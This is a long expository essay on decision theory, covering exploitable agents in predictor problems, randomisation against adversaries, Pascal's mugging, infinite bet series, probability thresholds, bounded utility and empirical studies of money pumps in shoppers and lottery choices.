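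Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, makes a similar point about the Frustrater, a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A predictor puts all $100 in one box if she expects the agent to take the other, and $50 in each if she expects it to take the envelope. At least one box must have an expected value of at least $50, so ordinary causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. Solomon combines causal decision theory with Buchak's rule. With r(p) = p², an agent that gives probability ½ to the prediction "envelope" and ¼ to each of the other two predictions values each box at $31.25, so it takes the envelope.

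He also lets the agent revise its beliefs as it notices which way it is leaning. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, this agent becomes indifferent between all three options when it is about 85% confident that it will take the envelope. Theorists who think it irrational to be cautious about utility can't use this defence, but Solomon says they can dismiss the envelope's attraction as another example of that caution.

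The same rule gives the buyer in the Adversarial Offer some protection. It values an even chance of $3 at only 75 cents, so it declines if it thinks each box is as likely to be empty as full. But the more confident it becomes that it will decline, the more likely it is that both boxes are full, and it values a 75% chance of $3 at about $1.69, which is more than the $1 price. The seller can also put more than $4 in each full box. At least one box then always looks worth more than its price, and she profits on average if her predictions are accurate enough. With $4.50 in a full box and an accuracy of 80%, the buyer loses an average of 10 cents. Caution therefore raises the accuracy the seller needs to guarantee a profitable sale from just over 50% to just over 75%.

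Switching to evidential decision theory is a more reliable way to refuse the boxes, but it has strange implications elsewhere. Neal describes a conscientious voter who supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter thinks that their decision indicates how many other conscientious people will vote. Under evidential decision theory, they should stay at home, because voting would be evidence of a high conservative turnout. Evidential agents can also be exploited. In 2015, Conitzer constructed a series of losing bets for them, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone may be woken more than once without remembering it.

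### Choosing at random on purpose

In Death in Damascus, another problem of this kind, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If Death's predictions are always right, the traveller dies whichever city they choose. But if the traveller lets a coin decide and Death can't predict how it will land, they survive half the time. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that evidential decision theory recommends using the coin in this version.

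Causal decision theory never strictly favours the coin toss. For fixed beliefs about where Death is, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the expected utilities of the two cities, which can't be higher than the better of the two. Solomon adds that a traveller who thinks the cities equally dangerous already estimates a 50% chance of survival in each, so the coin doesn't improve their estimated chances. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* uses the same problem to defend the causal theory, by following how a traveller's beliefs change as they deliberate.

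A causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer may toss a coin when it is indifferent between the boxes, but a buyer that settles ties alphabetically follows causal decision theory equally well and stays predictable. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so the causal buyer picks a box without it and is as easy to exploit as before.

Randomising is a much better defence when the game has many rounds and the adversary can't react to each draw. Suppose an agent chooses between two options 10,000 times, and an adversary sets what each option pays in each round, between 0 and 1. If the agent follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can predict each choice, make that option pay 0 and make the other pay 1. The agent then earns nothing, while sticking with the option that paid more overall would have earned at least 5,000, since the two options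 together pay 10,000. Hoefer, in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, states the general result in terms of losses. With N options and T rounds, an adversary can make any deterministic rule lose 1 in every round, while the best fixed option loses at most T/N in total.

Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* presents learning rules that do nearly as well as the best fixed action against any opponent. One standard rule of this type weights the options.

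1. Give each option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each option's weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that option paid and η is a small positive number.

To see how well this does, compare two ways of measuring the total weight. Let G* be what the better option pays over T rounds, and G what the agent earns on average. The total weight starts at 2 and ends at e^(ηG*) or more, because the better option alone has that weight. In any one round, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηm + η²/8), where m is the agent's expected payoff in that round. (This step, known as Hoeffding's lemma, needs payoffs between 0 and 1.) Multiplying over all the rounds gives e^(ηG*) ≤ 2 · e^(ηG + η²T/8), and taking logarithms gives

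G* − G ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

With 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is smallest when η is about 0.0235. Each term is then about 29.4, so the agent falls short of the better option by at most about 59 on average. Against the adversary who always pays 1 on one option and 0 on the other, it earns at least 4,941.

Tossing a coin in every round would earn 5,000 against that adversary. But if one option pays 1 in each of 9,000 rounds and the other pays 1 in each of the remaining 1,000, the coin still earns only 5,000, while the weighting rule earns at least 8,941. The rule's shortfall stays small with more options. For N options, ln N replaces ln 2, so with a thousand options the shortfall is at most about 186. The shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks as the game goes on.

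The bound holds only if the agent sees what both options paid, including the one it didn't pick. To choose the best η, the agent must also know roughly how many rounds there will be. The adversary may know the rule and every past draw, but must fix the payoffs before the next draw. Someone who could foresee the draws could still leave the agent with nothing. The bound also takes the actual payoffs as given, though the adversary might have set different ones if the agent had chosen the same option every time.

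Whether randomising gives up expected utility by the agent's own estimate depends on whether the agent is choosing an option in a single round or a rule for all of them. In a single round, a draw can't have a higher expected payoff than the option the agent thinks better. If the draw selects the other option, the agent knowingly takes less, and if it thinks the two equally good, it gives up nothing. But at the start the agent is choosing a rule, and it knows that the adversary will work out whatever rule it adopts. A deterministic rule then has an expected total of 0 and the weighting rule at least 4,941, so an agent that maximises expected utility should choose to randomise. A causal decision theorist can agree, because the adversary sets the payoffs after the agent adopts its rule, so the rule affects them. The agent must then follow the draws even when it has a hunch about the better option,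 since an adversary who could predict its hunches could exploit them.

The protection lowers the total payoff when there is no adversary. Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and the other 0.4. A rule that always picks the option with the higher total so far ends up at most 0.2 behind always choosing the better option, whereas the weighting rule ends up about 29 behind. That figure hardly changes with the size of the gap or with further rounds, because every loss makes the rule less likely to pick the worse option in future. The softmax agent that an adversary could drain with repeated offers kept no such record of its past losses.

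If one of the two options is to refuse every offer, the bound also limits what an adversary can take. Suppose the seller of the $40 items offers a worthless one 10,000 times, and the buyer finds out what each item was worth even after refusing it. A buyer that never learns loses $400,000. A buyer that uses the weighting rule, with payoffs scaled so that $100 counts as 1, buys about 74 of the items and loses about $2,950. A buyer that works out at the start why the seller is offering them loses nothing.

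## Tiny chances of enormous prizes

An agent that maximises expected utility can work out why a seller is making an offer, conclude that he is almost certainly lying, and still pay him. This can happen if nothing limits how much utility an outcome can have.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and makes Pascal an offer instead. He offers to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger would keep such a promise (a quadrillion is a million billion), and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal hands over his wallet because the promise is worth 100 happy days to him on average.

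*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a version with a higher price. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 100 quadrillion has an expected value of 100, so an agent that pays 20 for it expects to gain 80. The mugger can then repeat the offer. After a thousand payments the agent is down 20,000, and the chance that it has received anything is about one in a trillion. If the broken promises cut the agent's estimate of the chance to a tenth, the mugger can offset this by promising ten times as much.

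*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares Pascal's mugging to a money pump. It isn't one by Gustafsson's standard, because the agent gets a chance at the prize that it values at more than the price and couldn't have had for free. But a mugger who knows he is lying is certain to profit each time.

People often defend maximising expected utility by saying that it pays off in the long run, but at one mugging per second, the agent would wait about 32 million years, on average, for a promise to come true. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case where even a very long run isn't enough. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an immense number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next offer. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads in 20 million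 tosses. Someone with unbounded utility accepts every time if the number of planets is large enough, even though refusing every time is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better over the whole series.

### Doubting bigger promises more

The mugger succeeds because he can increase the promise faster than the agent's doubts grow. Suppose the agent thinks the chance that he will deliver N is c/N. The promise is then worth c whatever N is, so an agent with c below 20 never pays 20. But if the chance is c/√N, the promise is worth c√N, which grows without limit. With c = 0.001, the mugger has to promise a little more than 400 million to make paying 20 worthwhile.

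The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the stronger kind of doubt is justified because very few people can ever be in a position to affect an enormous number of others. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this reasoning would make us far too sceptical elsewhere. Action on global warming could affect trillions of people over the coming millennia, so we would have to start by assuming that its chance of achieving anything was about one in trillions.

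Doubt also can't help when the odds are known. Fifty fair coins all land heads about once in 1.1 quadrillion attempts. If the agent trusted someone to pay out 100 quadrillion in that case, it should pay up to about 89 for the chance.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek accepts that an agent should sometimes take long shots. He would pay his pocket change to a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. He wouldn't pay a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic. His rule lets an agent ignore outcomes that could occur only if its whole understanding of the world were wrong. He admits that the warlord could be lying too, but if she keeps promising more to make up for her lack of credibility, she will eventually promise something outlandish.

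This stops Bostrom's mugger, but not one who argues without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it.

### Ivan's bets

An agent can be exploited even if it can be sure of the odds and of being paid. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) retells a puzzle from Vann McGee. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before he starts, he offers Bill a separate bet for every positive whole number. Bill values every dollar equally.

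| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

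Each loss is double the previous one plus $2, and each gain is double the previous one plus $3. Bet n gains 3·2ⁿ − 3 dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ. From the second bet on, it loses 3·2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so its average gain is 1/2ⁿ dollars. Every bet is therefore worth taking, and Bill takes them all.

But the loss on each bet is $1 more than the gain on the one before. If the first tails comes on toss 3, Bill wins $21 on the third bet, loses $22 on the fourth, and neither wins nor loses on the others, so he loses $1 overall. He loses the same amount if the first tails comes on any other toss, and if it never comes, he loses $1 on the first bet. Since Bill loses $1 however the coin lands, Ivan can collect it without tossing the coin.

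Suppose Bill takes only the first ten bets. He then has a 99.8% chance of losing $1 and a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069. On average, he gains almost $2. Each extra bet makes the prize larger and less likely. If he takes them all, there is no last bet to win, so only the loss remains.

### Whether foresight helps

In Gustafsson's own endless series of offers, anyone who accepts every offer loses all the winnings and pays a fee. He argues that foresight protects the agent. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, it would foresee that accepting leads to the fee and that refusing leaves it with what it has. It would therefore refuse, so rationality can't require it to accept every offer.

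This argument works because a refusal ends the series. Suppose instead that Ivan offers the next bet even if Bill refuses the last one. Bill is deciding on bet 2 and expects to take all the others. He loses $1 if he takes bet 2 as well, but an average of $1.25 if he refuses it, because he misses a gain of 25 cents. The same goes for every other bet. Each acceptance is right given what Bill expects to do about the rest, so he can accept every bet even though he perfectly foresees the loss.

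If Ivan does leave at the first refusal, Gustafsson's argument shows that Bill shouldn't take every bet, but not where he should stop. Wherever he stops, one more bet would have been worth more. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is that the agent should keep what it started with, because no later stopping point is special and any reason for stopping there would be arbitrary. For Bill, that means turning down even the first bet, which he can lose only if a fair coin never lands tails.

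Bill would do much better to commit himself to ten bets, and any larger number would be worth less than a tenth of a cent more. Arntzenius and colleagues emphasise how much the ability to commit matters, since an agent that decides about all the bets at once can make money, while an equally rational agent that decides one by one may be ruined. They conclude that sure losses from infinitely many bets don't show that anything is wrong with unbounded utility. That is a reasonable conclusion about infinity, but Gustafsson can't easily accept it, because Bill knew all the offers in advance and still ended up with a souring of what he could have kept, which is Gustafsson's own test for irrational preferences.

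Another of their puzzles leads to a pump with only two choices. Ticket A pays $1 with probability 1/8 and $2 with probability 7/32. After that, each prize is twice the last and three quarters as likely, so A's average payout is infinite. If A pays $1, ticket B pays $2. Otherwise B pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. Whatever A pays, B pays at least a seventh more on average, and because the relation is symmetrical, the reverse is also true. In the original puzzle, Bill pays a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back.

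Bill might avoid this by noticing that the two tickets offer the same chances before the draw. But suppose the adversary will announce what A pays and then offer B in exchange for A and 10 cents. Bill will accept whatever the announcement is, since on average he gains at least 28 cents before the fee. So if he keeps A now, he will end up with B minus 10 cents, which offers the same chances as A minus 10 cents. If the adversary offers to cancel this plan for 5 cents, Bill should pay, though he could have kept A for free by refusing both offers. This is the Independence pump with infinitely many possible results of the draw. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utility violate versions of Independence that cover infinite mixtures, and are therefore open to money pumps.

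Gustafsson limits his defence of expected utility theory to prospects with finitely many outcomes. That restriction excludes the two tickets but not Ivan's bets, because each bet has only three outcomes and the full series has one. But Ivan has to make infinitely many offers, and neither adversary could operate with a finite amount of money. With a billion dollars, Ivan could cover only the first 28 bets, and would lose about $2 on average by offering them.

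### Treating small chances as zero

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any chance below some threshold. Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that someone who always maximises will in some situations almost certainly end up needlessly poor and close to death. An agent with a threshold deliberately passes up expected utility, because it ignores chances it knows to be real.

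An adversary can exploit an agent that treats chances below some threshold as zero. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the adversary offers the agent one cent to take a 1-in-2,000 risk of losing $1,000. The risk costs 50 cents on average, but the agent ignores it and takes the cent. If the agent judges each offer on its own, after 2,000 offers it will have collected $20 against an expected loss of $1,000, with a 63% chance of having lost at least once. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a similar game with a 20-sided die that works against someone who ignores chances of 1 in 20 or less, and the game can be adapted to any threshold.

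Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, who also defends ignoring small chances, answer a related objection by saying that an agent should judge similar choices together. This solves the problem if the agent knows which offers are coming. The agent would still accept two of the one-cent offers, whose combined risk is just under 1 in 1,000, but would refuse a series of three or more.

Judging a series as a whole exposes the agent to a different pump. Suppose the agent values every dollar equally and has a raffle ticket with a 1-in-600 chance of winning $1 million. If the ticket wins, the adversary will offer to swap the million for a coin toss that pays $10 million on heads. The agent would accept, because the toss pays $5 million on average and a 50% chance is far above the threshold. But before the draw, the chance of winning both the raffle and the toss is 1 in 1,200, which the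 agent treats as zero, so it expects its ticket to become worthless unless it can stop the offer.

The ticket as it stands is worth about $1,667 to the agent, so the agent will pay almost that much to prevent an offer it could decline. By comparison, the agent with the sure million paid only 1.5% of what it had. Kosonen shows that ignoring small chances violates Independence in this way, because mixing prospects can lower a chance from above the threshold to below it.

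### Kosonen's search for a defence

A myopic agent doesn't pay to prevent the swap, but the adversary can run the trades in the other direction. He starts the agent with the 1-in-1,200 chance of $10 million, which it considers worthless. He then charges it $1,000 to exchange this for the 1-in-600 chance of $1 million. If the ticket wins, he charges another $1,000 to swap the million for the coin toss. The agent ends up with the chance it started with, and has paid at least $1,000.

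Kosonen also describes a series of bets that leads a myopic agent into the kind of long shot it meant to avoid. The first gives a 1% chance of $10 and otherwise costs a cent. If the agent wins, it can swap its $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10. If it wins again, it can swap the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. Each bet looks good, and its 1% chance of winning is above the threshold, but the chance of winning all three is one in a million.

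A resolute agent would plan to keep the million if the ticket won, and so wouldn't pay. Keeping a million instead of tossing a coin for ten million is easy to defend, but Kosonen shows that the same policy can require much worse choices. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance that the agent will face a gamble with a 40% risk of death and a penny if it survives. Otherwise, it gets a penny. The overall risk of death is 0.08%, so the agent ignores it and treats the arrangement as a certain penny.

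Now suppose that if the gamble comes up, the agent can leave it by giving up the penny. From the start, the plan to leave looks slightly worse than the plan to stay, because leaving carries a 1-in-500 chance of getting nothing. The resolute agent therefore stays and runs a 40% risk of death for a penny. A sophisticated agent would leave, but would bind itself beforehand to stay if it could. Kosonen considers this an objection to ignoring small chances, even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

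She also adapts Ahmed's self-regulation, which avoids options that may lead to a plan the agent wouldn't pick from the full list. This doesn't help in the raffle, because whatever the agent does, it foresees either paying the fee or ending up with the coin toss, and it wouldn't pick either from the full list. A narrower rule forbids only plans that cost more than an otherwise identical one. This stops the agent from paying, but the agent then ends up with the chance it regards as worthless. The adversary can also get round the rule by slightly changing the odds of the ticket the agent keeps by paying, so that the two plans differ in more than cost.

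*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024), the published version of the argument, concludes that the pump undermines the case for ignoring small chances, and that much of the discussion applies to other rules that violate Independence. The penny gamble is a stronger objection than the pump. Someone may reasonably accept paying to control their later self for the sake of caution, but it's hard to see what could justify accepting a 40% risk of death for a penny.

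A threshold also makes the agent care a lot about tiny differences in probability. If 0.1% is the lowest chance that still counts, a 0.1% chance of $1 million is worth $1,000 to the agent, and a 0.0999% chance is worth nothing. The agent would pay almost $1,000 to move from the second chance to the first, although this raises its expected winnings by only $1. Kosonen considers this less serious than the raffle, because the agent at least gets something for its money. She suggests that gradually reducing the weight of chances near the threshold would lower the price, but finds that larger prizes can offset the reduction.

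### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

The agent with the threshold won't accept even a tiny drop in probability that takes the chance below 1 in 1,000, however much better the prize. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that any theory that avoids such refusals must have one of two other faults.

They illustrate this with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies soon afterwards.

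A theory is timid if, for any percentage cut in probability, however small, there is some prize and some chance of winning it for which no larger prize would make up for the cut. A theory is reckless if, for any sure gain, however good, and any chance, however small, there is a finite prize large enough that the chance of winning it is better than the sure gain. Many philosophers call recklessness fanaticism, as *Expected Value Fanaticism* does. The argument that a theory must be timid or reckless unless it gives up transitivity has four steps.

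1. Suppose the theory isn't timid. Then there is some fixed cut, perhaps 0.1% or perhaps much less, that a large enough increase in the prize always makes worthwhile.
2. Start with any sure gain and accept such a cut again and again, increasing the prize each time. Each prospect is better than the one before it.
3. Because every cut takes the same percentage off the probability, it eventually falls below any positive number we care to name. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the sure gain.
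4. Raising the probability of the final prize back up to the number we named can only improve the prospect, so that is also better than the sure gain. The theory is therefore reckless.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone calculating an expectation, so an agent can't avoid the choice by changing its formula. An agent with unbounded utility is reckless, and the mugger profits from it. An agent that would take every trade but prefers the first ticket to the last has cyclic preferences, so the upfront pump works on it. Neither the mugger nor the pump can exploit a timid agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

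Some people think recklessness is less absurd than it sounds. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* rejects recklessness but grants that people are prone to biases when they think about small probabilities. The feeling that one chance in 10²¹ is nothing may be one of these biases. But Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't depend on how people feel about any particular probability, and a reckless agent must accept odds far worse than this.

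### Putting a limit on utility

An agent can be timid and still maximise expected utility, as long as its utility has an upper bound. Suppose x extra years of happy life have a utility of x/(x + 1,000). More years are always better, but the utility never reaches 1. This agent accepts the devil's first six trades, which give it a 99.4% chance of a million years. It refuses the seventh, and would refuse any number of years in exchange for a further 0.1% cut in probability. This is because a million years has a utility of about 0.999001, and 0.999 times any utility below 1 is less than 0.999.

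An upper bound on the agent's utility also stops the mugger, if the bound is low enough. If nothing can be worth more than 20 billion to the agent, it won't pay him 20 unless it thinks the chance that he will deliver is better than one in a billion, however much he promises. To refuse to pay 20 for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, the agent needs a bound of no more than 20 quadrillion. Since a mugger can also make threats, the agent needs a lower bound on its utility as well.

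Ivan's series also fails if Bill doesn't care about winning more than $1 million. Bill then turns down the nineteenth bet, which would pay about $1.6 million but is twice as likely to lose him $786,430. He still accepts the first eighteen, whose average gain is almost $2. He can also no longer prefer ticket B to ticket A for every amount A might pay, because the tickets offer the same chances and now have the same finite expected utility.

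Arntzenius and colleagues call bounding utility part of a "craven line of retreat", because it seems to rule out the hard cases by assumption. But as Kosonen points out, the standard axioms already require a bound if they cover prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Without a bound, a prospect can have infinite expected utility, such as one that gives a utility of 2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Even a tiny chance of it would be better than any ordinary prospect, which Continuity forbids. The bound therefore follows from principles that many people accept for other reasons.

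The drawback is that the bound applies to things that seem to matter without limit. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life eventually add almost nothing, whether because of boredom or for some other reason. They find the same claim even less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved. If the total value of happy lives has a limit, how much another life adds depends on how many others there are. Whether a risky rescue is worthwhile could then depend on how many people live in a distant galaxy that the rescuers can't affect.

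Kosonen finds another problem for theories that add up everyone's welfare but put a bound on the value of the total. Suppose two people can each have ten happy years if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, or 4.9 happy years for certain. If we judge each person's prospects by their expected number of happy years, the coin toss is better for both. But if a total of x years has a value of x/(x + 10), the coin toss has an expected value of about 0.33 and the certain option about 0.49, so the theory recommends the certain option even though it is worse for both people.

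*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that an immortal agent would one day reach the limit of its utility and have no reason to do anything more. This would happen only if the agent could actually reach the limit. On a curve like the one for years of life, another year always adds something. A milder form of the problem remains, because another year might add so little that the agent would prefer a small pleasure such as a biscuit.

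A lower bound may be harder to accept. Suppose x years of misery have a utility of −x/(x + 1,000). An agent with this utility function satisfies all four axioms, so no pump that relies on violating them works on it. But if it faced a million years of misery, it would accept any longer period, even a trillion years, in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability of misery. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections to timidity are especially strong here.

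## How much is lost in practice

Real people violate the axioms, and economists have tried to measure their inconsistency in money. Most of the figures describe what an adversary could take if he knew someone's preferences and controlled the offers, not what sellers have actually taken. The clearest cases of actual losses involve buyers who overlook part of the price.

### The money pump index

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a two-purchase example, which is easier to follow with fruit filled in.

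| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a pear | $2 | $1 |
| Shopper buys | 1 apple, 2 pears for $5 | 2 apples, 1 pear for $5 |
| Arbitrager buys | 2 apples, 1 pear for $4 | 1 apple, 2 pears for $4 |

In January the shopper could have bought the February basket for $4, so paying $5 for the January basket suggests they preferred it. In February their choice suggests the opposite. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, and an arbitrager who starts with a spare pear can profit from them. Each month he buys the cheaper basket and sells the shopper the one they want, both at the shop's prices. After two months he has made $2 and has his pear back.

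The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, is the arbitrager's profit as a share of what the shopper spent. If the shopper buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Here the index is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

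The shopper gets the same fruit for the same money as in the shop, so this arbitrager doesn't make the shopper any poorer. The shopper could have saved the $2 by buying the two baskets in the opposite order. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones exist.

### Two years of groceries

They applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 pairs of periods to compare. In 395 households, at least one pair violated the axiom. Looking for cycles of three or four purchases added only one more household. (They didn't check longer cycles, because there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible ones.)

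The violations were common but small. The median index was about 6%, which the authors put at $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Applying that percentage to the full two years would overstate the loss, because it covers only the periods in a violating pair, and the median household with violations had two such pairs. At average spending, an arbitrager who exploited both would have made about $51, or about 1% of the household's food spending over the two years.

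Some or all of these violations may not be real. The authors used shelf prices, but households sometimes paid less because they had coupons. When the authors treated the coupon discounts as errors in the recorded prices, they couldn't rule out such errors as the cause of any of the violations. Their test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could rule them out for only about 5% of the violations. Changing tastes might also explain some inconsistency, since people want more ice cream in summer. But the index was no higher between summer and winter than between other seasons.

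A low index doesn't mean that a household has sensible preferences either. In a simulation of shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom. They would be almost impossible to pump, although they have no preferences.

The size of the loss also depends on the measure. An older index, from the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how much slack is needed in each budget to remove the inconsistency. Its median for the same households was 2.4%. Echenique and colleagues construct a case with three purchases where a tiny amount of slack removes the inconsistency, yet the arbitrager could take nearly everything the shopper spent. Other economists count the violations or look for the largest consistent set of purchases, according to *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, but neither approach gives an amount of money.

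All of these data concern grocery purchases in which people knew what they were getting. They are evidence about cyclic preferences but not about Independence, which applies only when chance is involved.

### The most an arbitrager could take

The index averages over separate violations. Lanier and colleagues instead compute the total an arbitrager could make from a whole record of purchases. He sells the shopper each basket on the day they want it, and buys the same baskets in whatever order costs him least. Finding that order is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of matching supplies to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the supplies are baskets and the destinations are dates.

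They prove that this total equals the least that the shopper can have wasted, assuming the shopper aims to maximise the utility of the goods minus the money spent on them. To find the least, they use whichever utility function makes the shopper look best. They also show that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, an arbitrager who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up can make as much per period in the long run as one who foresees every purchase.

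The total is at least as large as the amounts that Echenique and colleagues measure, partly because it covers behaviour that their axiom allows. Suppose someone buys one bag of coffee at £1 when they are short of money, and two bags at £2 after they have been paid. Their choices are consistent, because they couldn't afford the second bag the first time. But an arbitrager has cash when the shopper doesn't, so he could buy two bags at £1 and one at £2, sell the shopper what they want at the shop's prices, and make £1.

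A loss doesn't have to come from the shopper's preferences either. Lanier and colleagues consider a shopper who chooses perfectly but relies on outdated prices. The fruit buyer may be such a shopper, since someone who mixed up January's and February's prices could sensibly have bought both baskets. Gustafsson's standard requires the agent to know what is on offer, so by that standard the $2 loss would be a sign of ignorance.

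### Which pumps could find a victim

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn to choose between lotteries. Each person saw the same 15 menus five times, without learning how any lottery had turned out. The menus had two to four lotteries with prizes of up to £24 or €24. At the end, each person played out one of their 75 choices for real money. Participants could postpone a choice, but if that menu came up for payment, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 50p or 50 cents.

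Two of the menus tested Independence. Each offered one of the pairs below.

| Ticket | Chance of nothing | Chances of prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 25% | 30% of £10, 45% of £20 | £12 |
| B2 | 25% | 40% of £9, 35% of £24 | £12 |
| C1 | 62.5% | 15% of £10, 22.5% of £20 | £6 |
| C2 | 62.5% | 20% of £9, 17.5% of £24 | £6 |

Each C ticket gives a 50% chance of getting the corresponding B ticket and a 50% chance of nothing, so Independence requires the same preference in both pairs. When Dohmen and Gerasimou combined all five rounds and counted anyone who had picked both tickets in a pair as indifferent between them, 37% of people violated Independence. When each round was analyzed separately, the share fell from 32% in the first round to 25% in the last.

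An adversary couldn't necessarily pump all of these people. Someone who always picked B1, and picked C1 four times and C2 once, counts as violating Independence, though the single C2 may have been a slip. At least 18 of the 114 people in the 37% are included because they postponed the choice between C1 and C2 every time. To use the Independence pump, the adversary needs someone who reliably prefers B1 to B2 and C2 to C1, or the reverse. In the first case, he could give them C2 as a coin toss for B2, then charge them a fee to not be offered B1 in exchange for B2 if they win the toss. The choices don't show how much they would pay.

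The test also misses some agents that an adversary could money-pump. An agent with r(p) = p² passes the test whatever its utility function, because halving the chance of every gain divides all the weights by four and leaves its ranking of the tickets unchanged. This agent also makes both Allais choices and pays to get rid of an offer.

The money pumps against cyclic preferences would not have worked on anyone in this experiment. About half of the participants violated Transitivity when the authors combined the rounds, but nobody consistently chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. Within single rounds, the share who violated Transitivity fell from 25% to 12%. Most violations involved lotteries with similar averages. They were most frequent among three lotteries that all averaged £12 and differed only in how spread out the prizes were. The authors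 suggest that some people didn't care about the spread and so were indifferent between the three. Such people's choices could form a cycle, but they would have no reason to pay to swap one lottery for another.

This doesn't rule out the cycles regret theory predicts, because those come from comparing what different tickets pay on the same draw, and the experimenters played out only the lottery a person had chosen.

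Even without feedback, practice raised the share of people whose choices fitted expected utility theory from 24% in the first round to 40% in the last. The average time per choice fell from 21 seconds to 8. An adversary who needs a stable inconsistency may therefore see it fade as he repeats his offers.

### Competition between sellers

An adversary must also keep other traders away. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, by the economist David Laibson (2018), describes an agent that has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Its utility each day is the logarithm of what it consumes, and it always gives each future day half the weight of the present day. Today it therefore cares equally about the next two days, and it wrongly expects that tomorrow it will still care equally about them.

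| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders, first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A single trader first offers to even out consumption between days 2 and 3, which the agent prefers today. The next day, he offers to move consumption back to day 2, which the agent now prefers. He takes a cut of each trade, so the agent ends up with less on every day. If traders compete, they undercut one another until the cut disappears, and the agent makes the same kind of trades but ends up with what it started with. An agent that predicts its change of mind loses nothing, even to a single trader.

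Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove this result for any preferences that are separable over time, meaning roughly that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another. The proof holds whatever the agent believes it will do later. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that also protects the agent, but notes that a competitive equilibrium may not exist if preferences over time aren't transitive. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically extend to the candidate with the dean's three contracts.

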